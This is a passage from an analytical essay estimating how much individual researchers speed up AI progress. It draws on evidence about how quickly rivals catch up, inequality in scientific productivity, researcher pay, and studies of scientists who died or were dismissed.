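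In all five cases, at least one other group already had most of what it needed to open the same direction. This is partly because we chose famous successes. Histories of the field leave out any direction that only one person could have opened but didn't.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The lag of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) behind closed models is a rough check on these guesses. Epoch AI first estimated an average lag of three months on its capabilities index, and later estimated four months for the period since January 2026. The lag depends on the test. The best open models were about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In hacking and other cyber tasks they were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's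 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag also rises and falls around its average. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one leading developer jumped ahead, and others then worked out what it had done and closed the gap. So the lag is longer just after a new direction opens than in a year when none does.

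Rivals need roughly four to eight months to copy a product that is already on sale, but the lead time of a discovery can be much longer. A rival can train its own model on the product's output, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, using 3 per cent of the training compute.

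The time by which a developer trails the leader can also overstate the leader's head start in ideas. Many open-weight developers have the ideas but lack the chips, so a developer may trail by half a year even if it knows everything the leader knows. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance at the frontier to training compute, although it also finds that part of the gain in efficiency stays inside the company that made it.

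The lag is a better guide for someone deciding whether to publish or release a finding, because she wants to predict how soon others would copy it.

### Whether safety research sped up capabilities

Some people who went into AI research to make the technology safer may have sped up its development. The best-known case involves learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, led a 2017 paper that made the method work with deep neural networks. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

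Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that human feedback added little to what AI companies could earn at the time, because training on answers written by people worked nearly as well. He added that as the method became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. He also argued that safety researchers should generally have a small effect on the pace of AI development, because they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up.

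That general reason is a form of the headcount measure, and his critics in effect replied with the direction measure. A small group can have a large effect if it opens the right direction, and they thought this group had. Because of ChatGPT, investors and rival companies came to believe that language models deserved far more investment, which pays for chips. On this view the gain in efficiency hardly matters, because the method affected the pace mainly by increasing training compute.

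OpenAI's experiments support each side in part. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But training on written examples alone also greatly improved the answers. Google's LaMDA chatbot, which the company had not released to the public, held convincing conversations by 2022 without being trained by reinforcement learning from feedback.

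The disagreement is mostly about how much later a popular chatbot would have launched without the 2017 paper. If OpenAI could have launched one in the same month by training on written examples alone, the paper brought forward almost nothing. If the launch would have come six months later and investors would have waited for it, the capabilities that depended on their money came up to six months sooner because of the paper. DeepMind and Anthropic had also trained assistants with human feedback by late 2022, but they were building on the same 2017 work, which DeepMind researchers helped write, so they are poor evidence that others would have discovered the method independently. A delay of years seems unlikely with so many capable companies working on language models, but Christiano's headcount argument is too weak to rule out a delay of several months.

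Some safety researchers keep results private to avoid this kind of effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, decided in 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that such secrecy makes safety research worse and keeps it from the people who build the systems, while slowing AI progress only slightly. The essay quotes one participant who now thinks MIRI was too cautious. The participant no longer believes there was enough evidence for the fear that a useful way of thinking would spread from MIRI to other safety researchers and from them to OpenAI.

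One reply to the essay defends withholding ideas case by case. If an idea is correct and necessary for building general AI, the builders will eventually find it. A safety researcher can keep it to herself until they do, then talk openly about whatever depends on it.

Withholding an idea does little to slow capabilities if other groups would soon find it themselves. If they would need five years, withholding it could slow capabilities a great deal, but other safety researchers would also go without it for that time. The essay calls the slowdown minor but doesn't estimate its size. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer would have used MIRI's unpublished work. If none would have, withholding it had no effect on the pace of AI development.

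### Directions that wait for chips or for people

Estimates of lead time assume that somebody else would have pursued the same direction. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave one reason why they might not. She argues that an idea can win over a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Neural networks are her main example. Backpropagation and the type of network behind AlexNet both existed by the end of the 1980s, but they needed hardware that performs many calculations in parallel. That hardware became widely available only when researchers began using graphics chips made for video games.

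The wait for chips probably shortened the winner's lead in this case, because the Toronto and Lugano groups could both use the chips once they arrived. But the hardware lottery can also lengthen a lead, since chip makers now design for the calculations that Transformers need. Hooker's example of an idea that lost the lottery is the capsule network, an alternative design from Hinton that runs slowly on standard AI chips. Such a direction can remain impractical even while the field grows tenfold, because each newcomer buys the same hardware.

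Compute also limits who can recognise a good idea. At the smallest scales Gundlach and colleagues tested, the Transformer was only several times as efficient as the LSTM. They point out that a method could do worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones. A university researcher who had such an idea would test it, see it fail and give it up. Only the few companies with enough compute for large experiments could find out that it works, and with so few searching, whoever finds it first can expect a long lead over the next.

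Researchers can also be working on the wrong topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally the most prominent keywords were used, on a scale from zero (all equally common) towards one. The figure stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of the papers rose from 40 to over 55 per cent in the same period.

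They also counted 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, of which 53.81 per cent ended in AI. Up to half would have ended there even if as many people had left AI as joined it, but the figure does show that moves into AI outnumbered moves out of it by at least 70,000.

Lu and colleagues think each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one must draw on. They treat nouns in titles and abstracts as ideas, and find that new ones surged after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then became rarer. The number of ideas in use later fell below what their growth curve predicts, more steeply after the Transformer than after AlexNet. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a field that settles on common terms would appear to be running out of ideas. The pattern also cannot show that crowding around one approach caused the decline. A field may concentrate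 on an approach because it works, and the easy discoveries would run out in either case.

Crowding can still change lead times considerably. Tadepalli cites growth of about 140 per cent a year in the staff of AI laboratories since ChatGPT. Suppose that today's field would open a neglected direction at a rate of 0.1 a year. If the number of people interested in it grows as fast as the staff, the expected wait is 2.2 years. If staff growth stays the same but the direction's share of the field halves each year, the number interested grows by only 20 per cent a year and the expected wait is 4.8 years. A researcher who opened the direction today would therefore have more than twice the lead if the field were crowding onto other topics.

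Lu and colleagues note that neural networks, now the dominant approach to AI, were for decades a minority programme that most experts dismissed. They also say that neither citations nor peer reviews reliably predict which line of research will produce the next breakthrough. A researcher working on a neglected topic therefore cannot tell from her colleagues' lack of interest whether she is far ahead of them or pursuing a dead end.

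## Why a few researchers may account for much of the progress

The estimate of 17.5 minutes a year is for an average researcher. In most fields where people have counted research output, most researchers produce less than the average because a few produce many times more. If AI research is similar, most researchers contribute less than 17.5 minutes a year and a few contribute far more.

### Lotka's law

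The mathematician Alfred Lotka made the best-known early count in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926). He counted the entries under 6,891 names, all beginning with A or B, in an index of chemistry papers from 1907 to 1916, and those for 1,325 physicists in a short history that listed only outstanding contributions. In both, the number of people with *n* contributions was roughly the number with one contribution divided by *n*², so a quarter as many people had two contributions as had one, and a ninth as many had three. Nearly 60 per cent had only one. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, warned that later investigators had misapplied this law to other fields, including the humanities.

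In Lotka's table, the 71 chemists with more than 30 entries each make up 1 per cent of the names and have 17 per cent of the entries, about the same share as the 3,991 chemists with a single entry. Some of this inequality arises because Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author. The most prolific chemist, Abderhalden, had 346 entries in ten years, and Lotka noted that nobody produces that much unassisted.

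The law also fits badly at the very top. It predicts about 42 chemists with more than 100 entries, but the table has four.

### Small advantages that multiply

William Shockley reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. Publication rates were log-normal, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. A quantity tends to have this distribution when it is the product of many independent factors.

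In one of Shockley's explanations, described in McGill's *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, a researcher has to do eight things to publish a paper: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If her chances of managing each step are independent, her publication rate is proportional to the product of the eight chances. Someone whose chance is 50 per cent above average at every step then publishes about 25.6 times as fast as the average researcher (1.5^8). With a 10 per cent advantage at every step, she publishes 2.1 times as fast. Someone who is average at seven steps but has a tenth of the average chance at the eighth publishes a tenth as fast.

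The physicist Clarence Zener kept the multiplication but capped each factor. In his model, from *Statistical Theories of Success* (1970), each factor is equally likely to have any value between zero and its maximum. The average of each factor is half its maximum, so with *n* factors nobody can produce more than 2^*n* times the average. Zener found that three factors were enough to fit Shockley's data from a single laboratory, seven to fit the members of a society of clinical chemists, and about eight to fit Lotka's chemists, including those at the top. He interpreted the first three as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. Four more could be working conditions, such as time, equipment, technical help and stimulating colleagues, and the eighth was how closely a chemist's field matched the index. He named the factors after fitting their number, so the names are guesses.

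With three factors, the best possible researcher produces 8 times the average, and the top 1 per cent produce about 6 per cent of the total. With eight factors, these figures rise to 256 times and 23 per cent. If Zener's interpretation is right, much of the inequality between researchers comes from where they work, and a researcher's replacement inherits her equipment and colleagues. A researcher at a frontier developer might produce a hundred times as much as one at a poor university, but only three times as much as her replacement would at the same developer.

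Teams narrow the gap further because their members can divide the steps. If eight specialists each do one step, replacing one of them with someone who is 50 per cent better raises the team's output by half. That is far less than a factor of 25.6, but it is still as much as four members contribute on average.

AI agents could have a similar effect. If they do four of the eight steps equally well for everyone, a researcher who is 50 per cent better at each of the other four produces about five times the average, down from about 25 times when researchers did all eight themselves. But if agents also increase everyone's output a hundredfold, that researcher's lead over the average is much larger in absolute terms than it was before.

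### The share of the top 1 per cent

Economists often describe large incomes with a Pareto distribution, in which the proportion of people above a level *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*a*). If research output follows the same curve and *a* is above 1, the top fraction *p* of researchers produce a share of the total equal to

*p*^(1 − 1/*a*)

Output is more unequal when *a* is smaller. The rule of thumb that 20 per cent of people produce 80 per cent of the results corresponds to an *a* of about 1.16. At that value, the top 1 per cent of people produce about 53 per cent of the results (0.01^0.139).

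The table applies the formula to a field of 10,000 researchers who contribute 17.5 minutes of algorithmic progress a year on average. It assumes that each person's work counts in proportion to her output and that nobody replaces her if she leaves.

| *a* | Share of output from the top 1% | Yearly contribution of an average member of the top 1% | Yearly contribution of an average member of the other 99% |
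|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 19 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1.16 | 53% | 15 hours | 8 minutes |
| 1.5 | 22% | 6.3 hours | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 2.9 hours | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 5% | 1.4 hours | 17 minutes |

The figure for the top researchers changes by a factor of 14 over this range. For everyone else it changes by less than a factor of three, so a typical researcher doesn't need to know *a* precisely to estimate her own effect.

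Public data are not enough to determine *a* for frontier developers. In Lotka's table, the top 1 per cent's share corresponds to an *a* of about 1.6. Nielsen and Andersen (2021) found in *Global citation inequality is on the rise* that the most-cited 1 per cent of scientists received 14 per cent of citations in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2015, which would mean that *a* fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. Those figures cover science as a whole, and frontier developers publish only part of their work.

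Figures for a whole field may also not apply to a company that hires only from the top of it. If output follows a Pareto distribution, the best tenth of the field is as unequal as the whole, so selective hiring doesn't change *a*. If output is log-normal, the best tenth is much more equal than the whole field. For example, if the top 1 per cent of the field produce 20 per cent of its output, and a company hires exactly the best tenth, the top 1 per cent of its staff produce only about 10 per cent of the company's output. Researchers at some of the most selective employers may therefore be fairly equal in output.

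The shape of the distribution might help explain why people differ. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley's *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* distinguishes four types and links each to a different mechanism. Lotka was more sceptical, because curves like his fit so many phenomena that their shape is weak evidence about causes. Shockley, who later promoted eugenics, took the log-normal pattern as a sign of some fundamental mental attribute, but differences in equipment or reputation can produce it too. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability isn't, for example if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations.

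### Influence beyond a researcher's own output

Counts of papers leave out a researcher's effect on other people's work. A research lead who decides how a company uses its chips affects many more experiments than she could run herself. Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers and spends a third of its research budget on them and the rest on experimental compute. An average researcher then accounts for 0.017 per cent of its research effort. A lead who controls a tenth of the compute, and uses it 20 per cent more productively than her replacement would, adds about 1.3 per cent, or 80 times as much. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such differences in judgement are common, and Forethought's interviewees disagreed about the gains from better choices.

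People who set a company's research direction influence its progress for several years. Small groups started the lines of research behind much of the measured progress in AI, but other groups were usually close behind them. A leader who is wrong about what will work can also waste the efforts of hundreds of capable people. In that case, the company would have progressed faster under someone less confident.

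Some researchers also know things about large training runs that nobody has written down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that succeeded all had personal contact with people who had already made one work. Large training runs can also be hard to keep running. Meta had to restart the run for its OPT-175B language model by hand at least 35 times in two months. But Meta published its logbook, so some of this knowledge can be written down. Other developers can also work it out for themselves. In a Hoover Institution study, Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

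Well-known researchers also attract money and colleagues. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion that September with about ten employees and no product, so investors were paying for the founders. How much this affects the pace of AI development depends on where the money would otherwise have gone, since the same investors might have funded another AI company that bought just as many chips.

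*Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) reviews earlier research reporting that star scientists pass knowledge between groups, affect the productivity of researchers near them, and bring advanced science into new companies as founders or advisers. Most of that research concerns other fields, and stars may have productive neighbours partly because talented people like to work near each other. Changes after a star dies or leaves are better evidence of the star's effect on others.

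AI researchers have founded many companies, but few of those companies lead the field. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which became a frontier developer. Eight researchers wrote the Transformer paper, and seven of them co-founded companies, none of which has led the field for long. One of the seven, Noam Shazeer, returned to Google in 2024. A founder who takes colleagues with her may also slow the company they leave, so the new company's size may overstate her effect on the pace of AI development.

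### How concentrated AI talent is

The most detailed figures on AI talent describe companies, not individuals. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow people between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They counted a move as an AI move if the title or description of the job the person left contained a term from a list of AI keywords. The share of these moves going to the top tenth of firms rose from 55.8 per cent in 2010 to 73.0 per cent in 2022.

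Moves by workers outside AI were even more concentrated, with the top tenth of firms receiving about 83 per cent. The leading firms in AI also changed more often. In the United States, 72.6 per cent of the most central firms in the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent in the network for other workers. Firms outside the leading group therefore have a better chance of joining it in AI than elsewhere.

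The American firms at the centre of the AI network in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors, so the study covers many people who apply AI to banking or retail and never work on frontier models. It also ends in the year ChatGPT came out, so it misses the rush to hire AI researchers that followed.

Li and colleagues also found that when a firm's centrality in the network rose by one standard deviation, its value the following year was about 2.3 per cent higher, after allowing for its AI staff, other staff, assets and cash. We would expect this if people bring useful knowledge with them from other firms. But people also like to join companies they expect to do well, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

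Data on individual AI researchers come mostly from publications. Shirouyeh and colleagues used 46,341 AI publications from 2000 to 2019, by 162,561 authors, to predict who would become a star. The strongest predictors were the number of articles a researcher had written, the mix of disciplines in her group and her number of collaborative ties. All three could reflect ability, but a junior researcher in a famous group would also have more articles and more ties.

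There is no agreed definition of a star researcher. Studies use criteria such as at least 20 patents, a place in the top 1 per cent for citations in the field, or publication and citation rates more than three standard deviations above the mean. Defining stars as the top 1 per cent guarantees that they are rare, so a study must measure their output separately to show whether they matter.

### What pay suggests about a researcher's value

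Companies know more than outsiders about what their researchers do, and in 2025 some offered a few researchers extraordinary sums. The New York Times reported that Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, although Meta disputed the description. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and a Meta executive said he was exaggerating how many people had received such offers.

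Shockley would have found these offers rational. McGill explains that Shockley noticed the best researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than the average but could produce ten times as much, so an employer could pay them somewhat more and still get a bargain. Deitke's reported package of $62.5 million a year was about forty times the average stock compensation at OpenAI in 2025, which the Wall Street Journal put at $1.5 million per employee. Taken literally, this means Meta expected him to be worth dozens of ordinary researchers at a leading company.

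A researcher can be worth a great deal to an employer without being much better than the next candidate. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research compute, someone who makes it 1 per cent more productive is worth $100 million a year. Gabaix and Landier (2008) made a similar argument about chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*. They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise the company's value by only 0.016 per cent, which at a large enough company still justifies much higher pay. High salaries for AI researchers may likewise reflect how much their employers spend on chips.

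An offer to a researcher can also include payment for benefits that don't require AI as a whole to progress any faster. One is knowledge of a rival's unpublished methods, which helps a company that is behind but speeds up the best systems only if the new employer combines it with something the leader doesn't have. Another is keeping the researcher away from a competitor, which is valuable even if she would be equally productive at either company. A famous recruit also helps convince investors and other candidates that the company is serious.

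Shares make pay an even less reliable guide to a researcher's contribution. IBTimes UK reported in 2026 that Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could make some early employees worth more than $100 million each. That wealth mostly reflects when they joined and how much the company's value has risen since. An equally good researcher who joined in 2026 received far fewer shares for the same work.

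### Fame and luck

Some of the apparent inequality between researchers comes from how colleagues assign credit. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert Merton used Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. The title refers to a biblical verse in which those who already have receive more.

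In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) tested how much a scientist's status increases citations. They studied papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The quality of these papers was already fixed, so any additional citations after the appointment came from the scientists' new status. Citations rose only slightly compared with those of similar papers, and only for a short time. Among scientists who are already successful, fame alone therefore explains little of the difference in citations.

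Early success can bring researchers more resources. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared young researchers in the Netherlands who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding, although reviewers had given both groups nearly identical scores. If AI companies give more chips to people whose first projects go well, some of those people will produce much more than their colleagues without being more able. Somebody else with the same chips could have matched their output, so losing them would make little difference to the pace of AI development.

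Luck also affects individual results. Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be her first, her last or any in between. They explained this with a model in which a paper's impact is the product of *Q*, a fixed quality of the scientist, and luck, which varies from paper to paper. *Q* differed between scientists and stayed stable over their careers, but luck varied much more.

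This distinction matters when estimating an effect in advance. In the earlier log-normal example, the top 1 per cent produce 20 per cent of the output. If luck accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of output, the most able 1 per cent can expect to produce only about 10 per cent. The other top producers were lucky, and neither they nor their employers could have predicted it. A researcher who has made one famous discovery should therefore expect her next project to be less important, even if she is unusually able.

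### Large lists of contributors and small teams

The philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed in 1930 that science advances largely through the work of mediocre people. *The Ortega Hypothesis* (Jonathan and Stephen Cole, 1972) tested this by looking at whose work physicists cited. Even less distinguished physicists mostly cited a small elite, and the Coles suggested that science might progress as fast with far fewer scientists.

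Their conclusion relies on citations as a record of what researchers use. In the 1980s, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts checked a sample of genetics papers and found that the references covered only about 30 per cent of the earlier work that had influenced the papers. Citations in AI also leave out much of the work that researchers depend on. AlexNet depended on thousands of online workers who had sorted the photographs in ImageNet, and almost nobody could name one of them.

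Even when a project depends on many people, each of them may be easy to replace. Any one of ImageNet's workers could have stopped without delaying the dataset by more than a few minutes, because others were available to do the same task. Progress can need many minor contributors while its pace depends much more on a few other people.

The number of authors credited on large-model papers has grown from eight for the Transformer and 31 for GPT-3 to more than 3,000 for Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. A list that long gives the same space to someone who designed the training method and someone who tested the finished product, so readers can't tell from it how unequal their contributions were, though it does show that a handful of gifted people could not have built the system by themselves.

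*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) helps reconcile the two views. Wu and colleagues examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests it had replaced its sources. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. AI seems to fit this pattern, since eight people introduced the Transformer and thousands have since turned it into products.

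The same scientists did more disruptive work on small teams than on large ones, and this accounted for most of the difference between small and large teams. The difference is therefore not strong evidence that a few people are irreplaceable. If the same pattern holds in AI, a small team's new ideas depend partly on its size, and a capable substitute who joins from a large team may become more original too.

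## What happened when leading researchers died, were dismissed or left

If an AI developer slows down after a researcher leaves, the cause may be whatever made her leave rather than her absence. Her project may have been failing, or a rival may have thought her next idea was very valuable. Economists have therefore studied scientists who left their work for reasons unrelated to how promising it was. Some died suddenly, and others lost their posts because of their ancestry or politics.

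### Why a sudden death works as an experiment

A heart attack doesn't depend on whether a scientist's field is about to flourish. If her colleagues then publish less than similar people whose own colleague survived, her death is the likely cause. An economist divides the colleagues' output after the death by their output before it, and compares this ratio with the same ratio for a matched group:

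effect = (after ÷ before, her colleagues) ÷ (after ÷ before, matched group) − 1

Suppose a researcher dies and her colleagues go from 20 papers a year to 18, while the matched group goes from 20 to 19.5. Her death has reduced her colleagues' output by about 8 per cent. Comparing the two groups accounts for ageing, changes in research funding and anything else that affected everybody, but only if their output was following similar trends before the death. An economist can check this from the groups' earlier publications.

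### Co-authors of scientists who died

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang applied this method to 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors at medical schools. They matched 96 per cent of these co-authors with co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. The matched co-authors had similar career lengths, publication records and histories of working with an eminent scientist.

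After the star died, co-authors' output fell by 8.2 per cent relative to the matched group, with papers in frequently cited journals given more weight. Excluding papers written with the star, the fall was 5.3 per cent. It became statistically clear only after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that co-authors needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many felt the loss only when they had to apply for their next grant.

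On average, co-authors' last joint paper with the star was nine years old, so most had not lost a current collaborator. Whether they studied the same topics mattered more. The estimates imply a fall of about 17 per cent for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and about 6 per cent for the rest. Co-authors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere, and the star's connections to the committees that award public research grants made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that co-authors lost a source of ideas more than a source of favours, although they could not rule out that some stars had helped their co-authors with journal editors.

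The average star in the study had 47 co-authors. If each co-author loses 5.3 per cent of their independent output, the total loss equals the independent output of about two and a half co-authors. This is an upper limit, because a paper by two of the co-authors counts twice. Still, it suggests that a star's effect on colleagues' output can be as large as the star's own output.

### Outsiders who moved in

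A star's death may cause a smaller loss to the field than to co-authors, because other people may take up the star's questions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for those people in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* Their sample of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 was larger because it included deaths after long illnesses as well as sudden ones.

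They divided the scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields. Each consisted of one recent paper from the star's laboratory and all the papers that a medical database listed as similar. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, published a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, and the database listed 72 related papers. For comparison, the economists looked for other 1998 papers in *Science* by living stars of about the same age, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They found ten, including one on hepatitis C, and followed the subfields around those papers too. In all, they compared the 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others.

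After a star's death, papers by her former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the matched subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Both effects grew over time. Former collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the subfield's total output rose by about 5 per cent, though the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent.

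The total also excludes the star's own papers, which stopped when she died. If her laboratory had been writing more than about 5 papers for every 100 by other people, the subfield published less overall after her death, even on the central estimate.

The newcomers' papers were unusually influential. The table shows the change in the number of papers by people who had never worked with the star, grouped by how many citations the papers eventually received relative to all biomedical papers from the same year.

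| Rank by citations | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but mostly cited research from outside it.

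These scientists could presumably have entered earlier. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a public grant committee in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal, so very few could have blocked newcomers directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous scientist on her own subject. In support of this, newcomers' papers rose by 13 per cent after deaths among the more cited half of the stars, but by only about 4 per cent, which could be chance, after deaths among the less cited half. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the star's collaborators still sat on grant committees or had most of the subfield's funding. That pattern is weaker evidence, since such subfields may differ in other ways.

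The newcomers wrote more papers in the dead star's subfield and fewer elsewhere, so their total output did not rise. Science as a whole gained only if the new papers were worth more than the ones they replaced. Subfields gained most where the star's own research had been losing momentum, so the death of a star at her peak may be a much bigger loss.

### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the new Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics and political opponents from German universities. About 18 per cent of the country's mathematics professors lost their posts within a year, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Some departments lost several leading scientists and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the prospects of their research. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study how the dismissals affected the people and institutions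 left behind.

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed doctoral students in mathematics. Students in departments whose professors were one standard deviation better (a typical gap between a department and the average) were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. They also received 6.3 more citations over their lifetimes. The dismissals did the most harm to students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

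Established scientists seemed to cope better. Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2011) covers all physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists were no less productive after their department lost colleagues, even very distinguished ones. This agrees with the finding that co-authors at the star's own institution suffered no extra loss. Scientists seem to benefit more from people who work on the same problems than from people who work nearby.

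The department as a whole was still worse off. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment had a quarter of that effect, and only temporarily. One plausible reason is that money can rebuild a laboratory quickly, but good scientists prefer to join departments that already have good scientists.

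Experimental compute takes up a far larger share of an AI developer's research budget than buildings did in a 1930s mathematics department, and a developer that lost a tenth of its chips during a shortage might wait a long time to replace them. The comparison between researchers and buildings therefore doesn't show that researchers matter four times as much as chips.

### Where the scientists went

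Dismissed chemists could continue their work abroad, so Germany's loss was not necessarily a loss to chemistry. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the research fields of émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway, so Moser and colleagues repeated the comparison using the fields that dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, and still found a substantial increase. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to those fields, while inventors already working in them did not become more productive.

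The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a similar test in mathematics, with a very different result. More than a thousand mathematicians left, many for the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared Americans whose topics overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose topics did not. After 1992, the first group published less, was more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and was less likely to write a very highly cited paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the Americans' lost ones, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total had grown much.

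Limits on jobs and journal space probably explain much of the difference. American universities had a fixed number of posts for mathematicians, and leading journals a fixed number of pages, so a newcomer who succeeded often displaced someone else. Chemical patents had no similar limit. When AI developers are short of compute for experiments, their situation may be closer to that of the mathematicians.

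### What the losses add up to

The émigré chemists attracted newcomers when they arrived because they brought skills that few Americans had, whereas the biologists had dominated their subfields for years and newcomers came in after they died. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a leader who controls a field may help it when it is new, by getting everyone to build on the same assumptions. The same person can speed up a field early in her career and hold back alternatives later.

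The headcount measure combines effects that these studies separate. It treats a star's death as the loss of one researcher among thousands, which understates the loss to her co-authors and may overstate the loss to her subfield. Neither group alone gives the right total for the pace of AI development. That total would have to combine the co-authors' losses, the newcomers' gains and the work that newcomers abandoned, and no study has managed to do this for a whole science. The newcomers' total output stayed fixed, which suggests that much of the apparent replacement in a subfield is a loss somewhere else.

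A bigger problem for the direction measure is that a researcher can also delay a direction that other people would have opened. Suppose a respected research lead is so sceptical of a method that it is first tried a year later than it would have been without her. If the method doubles algorithmic efficiency, which is equivalent to about 97 days of progress in the best AI systems, her scepticism delays those systems by up to 97 days. She speeds up the field overall only if her own discoveries bring them forward by more than that delay.

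AI development may not follow the pattern in biology, because an outsider with a new idea about training large models needs thousands of chips, far more equipment than the modest laboratory needed to study yeast. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over when research requires expensive equipment, because insiders control access to it. The closest test in their data comes from the tenth of subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, where the effects were about as large as elsewhere but statistically uncertain. They leave open whether any of their results apply to research inside companies.

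### AI professors who left universities

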